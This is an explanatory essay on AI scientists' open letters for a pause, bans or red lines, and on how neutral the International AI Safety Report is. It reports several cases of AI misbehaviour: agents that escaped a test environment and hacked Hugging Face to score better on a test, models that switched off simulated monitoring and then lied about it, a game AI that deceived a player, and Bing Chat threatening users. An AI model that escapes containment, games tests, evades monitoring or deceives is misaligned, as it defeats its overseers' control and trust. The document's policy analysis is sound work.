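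Averages can also mislead when a decision requires consensus. In several of these experiments, the losses of trust were concentrated among people who already disagreed with the scientist or distrusted science. An average loss of a fifth of a point would hardly matter in a referendum, but in an IPCC approval session, a single delegation that regards the scientists as campaigners can hold up the text, however much the others trust them.

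## Open letters by AI scientists for a pause, a ban or red lines

Between March 2023 and September 2026, leading AI scientists signed six prominent public appeals about the most capable AI systems. In some they asked for a particular measure, such as a six-month pause or a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at almost every mental task, while in others they gave a warning or asked governments to prepare to act. Linus Pauling used much the same method against nuclear tests in the 1950s. Critics rarely call such appeals stealth advocacy, because the signatories say publicly what they want.

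### The pause letter and the extinction statement, 2023

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and the signatories replied that this point had come.

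Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter for a pause also asked governments for liability rules, more public money for safety research and regulators dedicated to AI, Fortune (2023) reported. The institute stressed in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would affect a very small group of developers and would not stop AI research in general or the use of products already on sale. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the businessman Elon Musk. The number of signatures eventually passed 31,000, but the institute had invited everyone to sign, so this is not a count of AI scientists.

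No leading developer announced a pause. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published a reply to the letter. They thought parts of it alarmist but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed political attention, and they asked the presidents of the United States and the European Commission to call a summit. The Act became law in 2024 and contains some of the signatories' lesser requests, such as duties for developers of the most capable models and the marking of AI-generated content. The signatories can claim little credit for this, because the Commission had proposed the Act in 2021 and EU governments had agreed in December 2022 that it should cover general-purpose AI.

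On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In Roussos's terms, they advocated paying attention to a problem rather than adopting a policy.

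Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address that September and proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in a speech on 26 October. He announced a government institute to test AI systems and proposed an international report on the science, but said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The following week, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU signed a non-binding declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

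Sunak's speech is strong evidence of agenda-setting, because a head of government cited the scientists to explain his actions. It also shows that a warning leaves the choice of policy open, since he could share the scientists' alarm without adopting the pause that many of them had requested two months before they signed the statement.

### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence, 2025

Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. They urged governments to agree internationally on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. According to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, the organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations signed.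 CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* lists Hinton, Bengio, the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba among the signatories, along with former heads of state and Nobel laureates. Fast Company South Africa (2025) quoted Bengio calling red lines "a crucial step towards preventing unacceptable AI risks".

The signatories were issue advocates, since they wanted a binding prohibition and a date for it, but they did not specify what governments should prohibit. Chinese and Western scientists had been more specific eighteen months earlier, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Leaving the red lines undefined probably made the call easier to sign, but it also left negotiators with the hardest task, defining a forbidden capability precisely enough for an inspector to recognise it.

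Two days after the appeal's launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. He was stating a general position, and there is no sign that the appeal prompted his statement.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories and described them as a bipartisan coalition. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did people outside the field, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

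This was the most demanding of the six appeals. The 2023 pause would have ended after a fixed period unless renewed, whereas this prohibition would continue until its supporters' conditions were met. One condition was a consensus among scientists, which would give them a formal part in a political decision. The drafters did not say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. No government has adopted the ban.

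### Company scientists ask for the means to slow down, 2026

Most signatories of the earlier appeals worked outside the leading AI companies, but employees of those companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace the automation of AI research. They feared that AI systems would soon do much of the work of building their successors, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control.

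*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list posted on GitHub by the user akrolsmir (2026), shows 1,134 signatures at launch, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. The named signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Support varied by company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reproduces a first-evening count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10, 3 and 2 per cent of their staff as listed on LinkedIn. The staff figures include many people who are not researchers.

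None of this was a request for a pause. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of the signatories and said that they did not want a pause, but wanted to be able to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories do not fit well into Pielke's typology. They were advocates because they pressed for one course of action, but that action was to create an option that governments did not yet have, which is closer to an honest broker's work.

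Two months later, on 28 September, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). The paper has more than twenty authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which speed up the work again, so that years of progress take months or less. The paper argues that only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI, while a developer could run millions of copies of a system able to do their job.

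Chan and colleagues urged governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, for instance by placing auditors inside them. They also urged governments to develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, which might include a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, the power to stop dangerous experiments and international agreements to slow down. Their third priority was to prepare emergency plans. They advocated preparation, but offered a choice of measures within each priority. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report on the paper, notes that they conceded that hardware limits, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could prevent an explosion. It adds that the company employees signed in a personal capacity.

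### Where the Red Lines deadline stands

By 24 November 2026, five weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement the Red Lines signatories wanted. That day the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His request in effect sets a new deadline at the end of 2027, a year after he leaves office in December 2026.

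Governments came closest to such an appeal on 21 September 2026, when the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). Such a threshold resembles a red line, but crossing it would lead to a meeting rather than a ban. The call is not binding and defines no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

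Leading companies had already adopted the idea of thresholds at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they promised to say at what point the risks of a system would become intolerable. The Red Lines campaign may have helped keep the idea under discussion, but the leaders could have taken it from several sources.

Scientists' longest-running attempt to obtain a red line for AI concerns weapons. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a letter in which thousands of AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Guterres later set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but campaigners accused Russia and the United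 States of blocking stronger language. Tegmark complained that governments had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year.

Even voluntary rules have become harder to agree on. Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* reports that about 60 countries endorsed principles for military AI at earlier summits, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the third, in Spain in February 2026, signed. The United States, which had signed before, refused. More scientists were campaigning over the same period, so the number of signatures on scientists' appeals is a poor guide to what governments will accept.

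### Letters and incidents as causes

Governments took AI risks more seriously in 2026 than in any earlier year, but that year's letters coincided with events that would have alarmed officials anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the change in mood to disclosures by the companies. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score better on a test. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later.

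The most forceful American measures came before the letter. In the two months before its publication, officials had restricted several new models, Nolan reports. Anthropic had to suspend two models for weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Officials acted because of what the systems could do. Earlier, in May, Trump had dropped a plan for longer government reviews of new models after a dispute inside the White House. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* attributes this to a last-minute call from his adviser David Sacks, and says the treasury secretary, who was worried about AI-led attacks on banks, was unhappy about it.

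OpenAI also paused training that summer in response to an incident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause. Both companies had supported pacing before the breach and the letter. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause. OpenAI followed within days, proposing an international organisation that could slow development if necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording and that he had discussed pacing with White House officials, so his access to the government did not depend on the letter.

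When officials explain why they acted, they cite incidents more often than appeals. On 3 September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). It opens with reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies, which the sponsors called a warning shot. The 22 leaders who signed the call of 21 September cited warnings from scientists and technology executives as well as systems that had evaded safeguards and broken into real networks. Their mention of those warnings is the best evidence that the appeals of 2026 influenced governments, but it does not show that the leaders would have kept quiet without the appeals.

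In Washington, the effect was limited to the agenda. Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's September meeting with Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But days before the intelligence explosion paper came out, Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". On 29 September, the day after the paper was published, heads of AI companies signed a White House accord promising to police themselves (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). One day is too short for the paper to have caused the accord, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let independent evaluators in.

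None of the main requests in the six appeals (a pause, a ban on superintelligence, an agreement on red lines and tools for pacing) has entered a binding text. The smaller requests may do better. After the July letter, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assessed its claims one by one, separating the claim that full automation of AI research is near from the claims that it would be dangerous and that an option to slow it down is a good remedy. The institute then made more than twenty recommendations, including that national AI institutes work together on verification. The signatories had stated a goal in a few sentences, and others did the broker's work of turning it into measures an official could consider.

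### What critics think the letters cost

Sacks has made the charge of exaggeration most bluntly. He told Fox in June 2026 that AI had become "the new climate change", an imminent catastrophe invoked to justify government intervention on very little evidence, and he spoke of a moral panic, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. But he conceded that Mythos was at the level of a cyber weapon and said he was open to evidence. Six weeks later OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which supports the signatories' claim that developers do not fully control their systems. The breach does not confirm the larger claim that such systems could cause human extinction, which depends on capabilities that nobody has yet observed.

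A long list of names can also exaggerate how far scientists agree on the remedy. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025, just before the Red Lines launch. The interviewees were split over red lines, but almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent. The sample is small, but it suggests that signatures should not be treated as a survey, because a letter does not record who disagrees with it. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, took no part in the September paper.

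Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the opposite complaint, that the July letter played the danger down. By his account, the public can take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while many signatories have the end of humanity in mind. Mowshowitz agrees that the drafters were ambiguous on purpose and thinks they were right, because plainer words would have lost them signatures. If Soares and Mowshowitz have read the drafters correctly, their wording comes close to the disguise that Pielke objects to, even though the letter made its request openly. An official who later learned what the signatories feared might wonder what else they had softened.

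In October 2023, LeCun, then at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would shut out competitors. The pause letter had already raised similar suspicions because Musk announced his own AI company less than four months after signing it. This objection applies more strongly to the July 2026 letter than to any other appeal, because all its signatories worked for leading companies, and a slowdown might keep those companies ahead. The signatories reply that each company expects to lose ground to competitors if it slows down alone, so they need a government to hold them all to the same rules. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI added that democratic processes, not individual companies, should decide the pace.

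That answer is reasonable, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. Foreign governments have another reason to be suspicious, because the signatories addressed their request to the US government. Whatever the signatories intended, a Chinese official could read it as a plan to slow everyone down while American companies lead.

Other critics said that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose research the pause letter had cited, replied in March 2023 that regulators should address the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power, not imagined future minds. The Future of Life Institute answered in its FAQs that it was also concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

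Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, they showed some participants headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. These participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The critics' point may still apply to governments, since ministries have limited staff and summits can cover only so many subjects.

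When the Red Lines deadline passes at the end of 2026 without an agreement or a catastrophe, opponents can say that the scientists raised a false alarm. The call set the date as a target for governments, not as a prediction of disaster, and argued that control would become harder as time passed. But the public may take the target for a prediction, as protesters did with the IPCC's figure for 2030. So far, the politicians who share the scientists' concern have responded to missed dates by setting new ones.

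Signing seems to have done the signatories little personal harm. Governments still consult them, and Bengio, who signed every appeal open to him, still chairs an assessment that governments commissioned. The July 2026 letter had 267 anonymous signatures, which suggests that some employees feared consequences, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. How the letters have affected public trust in AI scientists is unknown. Judging by the experiments on climate scientists, they would lose little trust by recommending a policy, but none of those experiments tested a call to prohibit a technology.

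### The case for campaigning

A minister can learn from a neutral report that a danger exists and how uncertain it is, but ministers receive many such reports, and few require a decision this year. A signed appeal also shows that the people who understand the systems best, some of whom earn their living from them, are worried enough to say so under their own names. Sunak quoted a sentence signed by hundreds of people, not a technical paper, and the international assessment of AI followed from the summit he was preparing. In that case, advocacy for attention to the danger came first and helped create the demand for neutral evidence.

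Scientists who keep quiet also affect the result. Companies will go on training larger systems unless someone stops them, so inaction becomes the policy whenever nobody argues for another option. Companies and investors who want to continue already have lobbyists, and people may take a scientist's silence for agreement with them, as one of Messling's interviewees found. A scientist who accepts this argument still has to decide whether a given letter would have better consequences than neutrality, and whether the pause or ban is wise.

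The July letter rests on a stronger argument, that some options disappear if nobody prepares them. For example, an honest broker cannot yet offer a minister a verified international slowdown, because nobody has built the means to verify one. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

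How much a letter can help depends on why the companies and countries are racing. Axios calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If so, learning that a rival's scientists also want to slow down does not change either side's incentive to race, and only inspections and penalties will work. But each side may prefer a joint slowdown and keep racing only because it doubts the other would slow down too. In that case, a public list of names from rival companies is useful in itself because it gives each side some reason to believe the other would cooperate. The July 2026 list did this for American companies but included no comparable group of scientists from Chinese ones.

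Opponents doubt that governments would leave tools for slowing AI development unused once they had them. Mowshowitz reports that some critics regard any preparation for an international agreement as a step towards tyranny. One OpenAI employee who signed promised his followers that he would fight to keep a pause from lasting forever. He may mean it, but he would have little say in when governments stopped using those tools.

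## The International AI Safety Report and the charge of hidden advocacy

A week after Rishi Sunak proposed an international report on the science of AI, the countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to support one. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both of that year's main appeals, became its chair. The IPCC inspired the project, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement by the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The report's writers summarise research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how to manage them. (General-purpose AI means systems such as ChatGPT that can perform many kinds of task.)

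People who sign open letters ask governments to act, whereas *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes itself as relevant to policy "but not in any way prescriptive" and leaves policymakers to decide how cautious to be. In Pielke's terms, it claims the role of science arbiter. Anyone who thinks the text still pushes governments towards caution is accusing it of stealth issue advocacy.

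### Who writes it, and from what evidence

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024) was ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The team published two updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) later that year, one in October on capabilities and one in November on safeguards and risk management. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, before a summit in Delhi.

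Even this was slow for AI. The first edition covered evidence up to 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3, which beat every earlier system on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note in his own name to warn readers that the text was already out of date.

About 100 experts contribute to each full edition. A writing group drafts it, and outside specialists, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on the drafts. Each participating government also nominates one person to an advisory panel. The 2025 panel included academics, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. Japan's nominee was from Sony. Panel members give technical feedback, but the writers decide what to do with it and the chair takes final responsibility.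 At the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary line by line. Because governments do not approve the AI report, their delegates cannot delete an awkward figure from it, but no government has committed itself to the findings either.

Britain has a conspicuous role in the report. Its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, and the Crown holds the copyright. Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, calls the publication a UK government report. The writers say they had full discretion over the content, but readers abroad may not read far enough to learn this.

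Many AI researchers post papers online as preprints, before other experts have reviewed them. The writers accept these sources if they judge the quality to be high. In 2025 they listed six signs of quality, including an original contribution, a clear account of methods and limitations, fair treatment of objections and influence among scientists. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write both editions of the report, contrasts this reliance on judgement with public health, where researchers grade evidence by a formal system before using it for policy. He still considers the report the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy, but says it records existing agreement and has no procedure for creating more.

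A loose rule on sources can let in errors, as when the IPCC took its false claim about Himalayan glaciers from a campaign group's publication. But a ban on preprints would have excluded much of the research on the newest AI systems, which are the ones governments ask about.

### The missing American nominee

Thirty countries nominated panel members for the 2025 edition. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues count 29, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD. The United States is the only one of the original 30 missing. Bengio confirmed that US officials had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. The Department of Commerce, which had supplied the American nominee in 2025, did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether the officials objected to the content or to taking part in an international project.

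The second explanation fits the rest of US policy. At the Bletchley summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke of addressing the full range of AI risks. Bommasani recalls that her successor, J. D. Vance, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety and was "here to talk about AI opportunity". In January 2026, a month before the second edition appeared, the administration announced that it would leave the IPCC as well. It had apparently lost interest in AI safety, whatever the writers said about it. That doesn't rule out an objection to particular findings, but nobody has produced one.

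Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Harvard and Princeton still worked on the 2026 edition, so the report lost Washington's endorsement but kept American expertise. The loss is serious, though, because most of the leading developers are American companies and only Washington can regulate them directly at home.

### Does the text lean towards caution?

Critics of AI risk assessments complain that assessors count only the risks, dwell on speculative dangers, depend on developers for evidence, and present a case for precaution as a neutral dilemma. Any of these faults would amount to stealth advocacy if the International AI Safety Report had it and its writers concealed it.

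The International AI Safety Report does not hide its scope. In an interview for Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the 2025 panel, described the job as asking "what can go wrong". The 2025 report calls the benefits of AI vast but places them outside its scope, and it says that sound policy has to weigh both benefits and risks. An arbiter may answer a narrow question, and governments chose this one at Bletchley. But a minister who reads only this report will still lack the assessment of benefits she needs to make a decision.

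The report's scope has since narrowed. The 2025 edition had thirteen sections on particular risks, and the 2026 edition has eight. Bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage no longer have their own sections, because the writers decided to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems and leave broader questions to others, including the UN's new scientific panel. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it, grew from about 10 per cent of the chapter on risks to about 15 per cent. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender's complaint about the pause letter, that talk of future catastrophe crowds out present harms, therefore applies better to the second edition than to the first. It still applies only in part, since the second edition also covers fraud, fake sexual images and cyberattacks.

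Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, complains that discussion of AI's added risks still rests on research questions and hypotheticals (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). The International AI Safety Report includes loss of control among the risks it covers, but partly agrees with him about it. The 2025 report called the scenarios hypothetical and reported a broad consensus that existing systems could not bring them about. Bengio and colleagues kept that judgement in the 2026 report. They write that loss of control would require a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. They describe experiments in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they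 had done, but add that models behaving in this way typically fail in basic ways or get caught.

These statements are careful, and events have since made some of them look too reassuring. The International AI Safety Report judged that AI agents could not yet work on their own for long without losing track. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. OpenAI regained control, so this was not the scenario in the report, but writers trying to raise alarm would be unlikely to err toward reassurance. Bengio was less guarded on the day the report was published, when he told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The InterAcademy Council had warned the IPCC about this kind of difference between a report's text and what its leaders say about it.

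The complaint about developers' evidence is harder to dismiss. Bengio's note on o3 relied on results that OpenAI chose to share about a model outsiders could not yet examine in ordinary use. One of the 2026 report's main findings on biological weapons is that several companies added safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that a model would help a novice. The report does mark with an asterisk every source that a for-profit AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. The asterisk appears on about one in four sources on what abilities a system would need to escape control and whether it would use them. But this count understates the report's dependence on companies, because independent researchers also study the models that companies let them see. The report lists this information gap among the main obstacles to good policy.

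Evidence from developers can make AI look either more or less dangerous than it is, and a reader of the report cannot tell which. To impress investors, a company may exaggerate what its models can do, or it may keep quiet about failures. Casper and his co-authors give an example of a company keeping quiet. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft corrected the problem but never published an account of the cause.

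The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face when AI changes faster than researchers can study it. According to the 2025 key findings, acting early might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting might leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the danger. Most readers will conclude that it is safer to act, since one mistake wastes effort and the other may be irreversible. The 2026 report changed the balance by warning that early measures might be harmful and that governments might entrench them. It also said that managing loss of control could require a lot of advance preparation, which is a factual claim about time, but a minister could easily take it as advice.

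Even with better wording, the dilemma would still favour caution, because the report excludes AI's benefits from its scope. Much of the harm from premature regulation would consist of benefits that people never received, such as a medicine discovered late. The report can therefore describe the harm from waiting in detail, but the harm from acting only in general terms. It states this limit openly, so "stealth" is the wrong word, but the effect on a hurried reader may be much the same.

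### How sure must a scientist be before giving a warning?

Even with complete evidence on both sides, the writers would have to make value judgements to report it, according to an argument the American philosopher Richard Rudner made in 1953. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, he said, but no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

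This is the problem of inductive risk. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *M* the harm from missing a real danger and *F* the harm from a false alarm. The expected harm is *p* × *M* if a scientist stays silent and (1 − *p*) × *F* if she warns. She should warn when the first is larger, which happens when *p* is above *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose two scientists, Anna and Ben, agree that the probability is 30 per cent. Anna thinks a missed danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, while Ben thinks the two mistakes would be equally bad.

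| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed danger, if a false alarm costs 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Warns when the probability is above | 10% | 50% |
| Expected cost of warning at 30% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Expected cost of silence at 30% | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| What he or she tells the minister | "This is dangerous" | "There is no good reason for alarm" |

Both are honest and have read the evidence correctly. If they give the minister only their conclusions, she will think they disagree about the science.

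Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, argued in 1956 that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do with it. Anna and Ben would then both say "30 per cent", and the minister would weigh the consequences herself. Jeffrey pointed out that a scientist cannot know every use people will make of a finding, and that no single standard of proof would suit every decision. For example, a batch of polio vaccine may be safe enough for animals but not for children. Rudner had already argued that announcing a probability of 30 per cent means accepting a hypothesis about the probability, so the scientist must still decide whether the evidence for it is good enough.

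In 2000, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's side by examining the judgements scientists make before they calculate a probability. Her example was research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, in which pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting every doubtful slide as a tumour misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms, and this choice affects the final figure even if the scientist never mentions values. Douglas accepted that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but not that scientists may believe something because they want it to be true.

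AI researchers make similar choices. The 2026 report includes a game-playing system that told another player it had not replied because it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Whether a researcher calls this deception or a program repeating the sort of thing people type depends partly on which mistake the researcher would rather make. The report deals with this problem by defining deception by its effects, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and makes no claim about what the system intended. Its rule on preprints also involves inductive risk. Admitting unreviewed papers reduces the chance of missing a new danger but increases the chance of reporting one that does not exist.

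Gregor Betz, a German philosopher, defended value-free science against Douglas in 2013. He argued that scientists can hedge a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. If they do not know that the probability is 30 per cent, they can say that it lies between 5 and 40 per cent, or that the evidence does not rule the danger out. Such a statement carries no serious inductive risk, because almost nothing could show it to be wrong. But it may be useless. Given a range of 5 to 40 per cent, a minister who shares Ben's values would not act, since the whole range lies below his threshold of 50 per cent, but a minister who shares Anna's values could not decide, because her threshold of 10 per cent falls inside it.

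The International AI Safety Report mostly follows Betz. It gives no number for the likelihood of loss of control, and words such as "plausible" do not stand for fixed probabilities, unlike similar terms in IPCC reports. The report says that experts disagree, and that the risk has an uncertain likelihood but might be extremely severe. These statements are true but hard to use. Hedging also doesn't make the choice of topics neutral. AI could cause a catastrophe and could cure most cancers, and an assessor who reports only one of these possibilities has influenced the reader without saying anything false.

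### Probabilities that nobody can check

Jeffrey's answer works only if there is a probability to report, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is none worth reporting for human extinction. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and his co-authors quote, they wrote that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". In an essay the same year, they argued that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. There are no comparable past cases of extinction by AI and no comparable theory to predict it, so an estimate of its probability is somebody's judgement expressed as a number.

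A 2022 forecasting tournament illustrates the difficulty. The median AI expert estimated a 3 per cent probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, estimated 0.38 per cent. If a government thinks that missing this danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it should act when the probability is above 1 per cent, which means acting on the experts' estimate but not on the forecasters'. Months of discussion between the two groups did little to bring their estimates closer.

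Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about the probability estimates but less so about the policy implications. A government that rejects every estimate must still decide whether to act, and if it does nothing, it behaves as though the probability were below its threshold for action. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. That works for cheap measures such as better security, but not for a pause, which looks sensible only at some probabilities.

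The argument largely does not apply to this report. Its writers offered no figure of the kind Kapoor and Narayanan object to, and both men worked on both editions, Kapoor in the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser. The 2026 edition does contain forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, but they concern what AI will be able to do by 2030, so anyone will be able to check them within a few years.

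### The charge that demands for evidence serve delay

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell worry about the opposite fault, that people who insist on strong evidence before regulating AI may be helping its developers, whether they mean to or not. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research. To show the resemblance, Casper and his colleagues take statements from a 1965 congressional hearing on smoking, a 1990 paper against action on climate change and a 2024 letter from members of Congress against a Californian AI bill, remove the names of the products, and invite readers to guess what each one is about, which is hard to do. They also quote a former research head at British American Tobacco, who came to think that demanding scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay".

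Rudner's problem explains why such a demand for more evidence is not neutral. Someone who refuses to act until a danger is 95 per cent certain behaves as if a false alarm were nineteen times as bad as a missed danger. Few politicians would openly defend that ratio, but saying "we need more evidence" can commit them to it without their having to defend it.

Casper and his co-authors also think that the available evidence is skewed. Companies disclose what suits them, researchers study what they can measure, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no data. Nine successful flights of the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, made engineers too confident before the tenth. They also point to the influence of industry money, and single out a 2024 article by Bommasani and sixteen others, who asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that would be hard to reverse.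 Five of the seventeen, including a vice-president of Meta and several company founders, had ties to companies and the article did not disclose those ties. A later note acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them.

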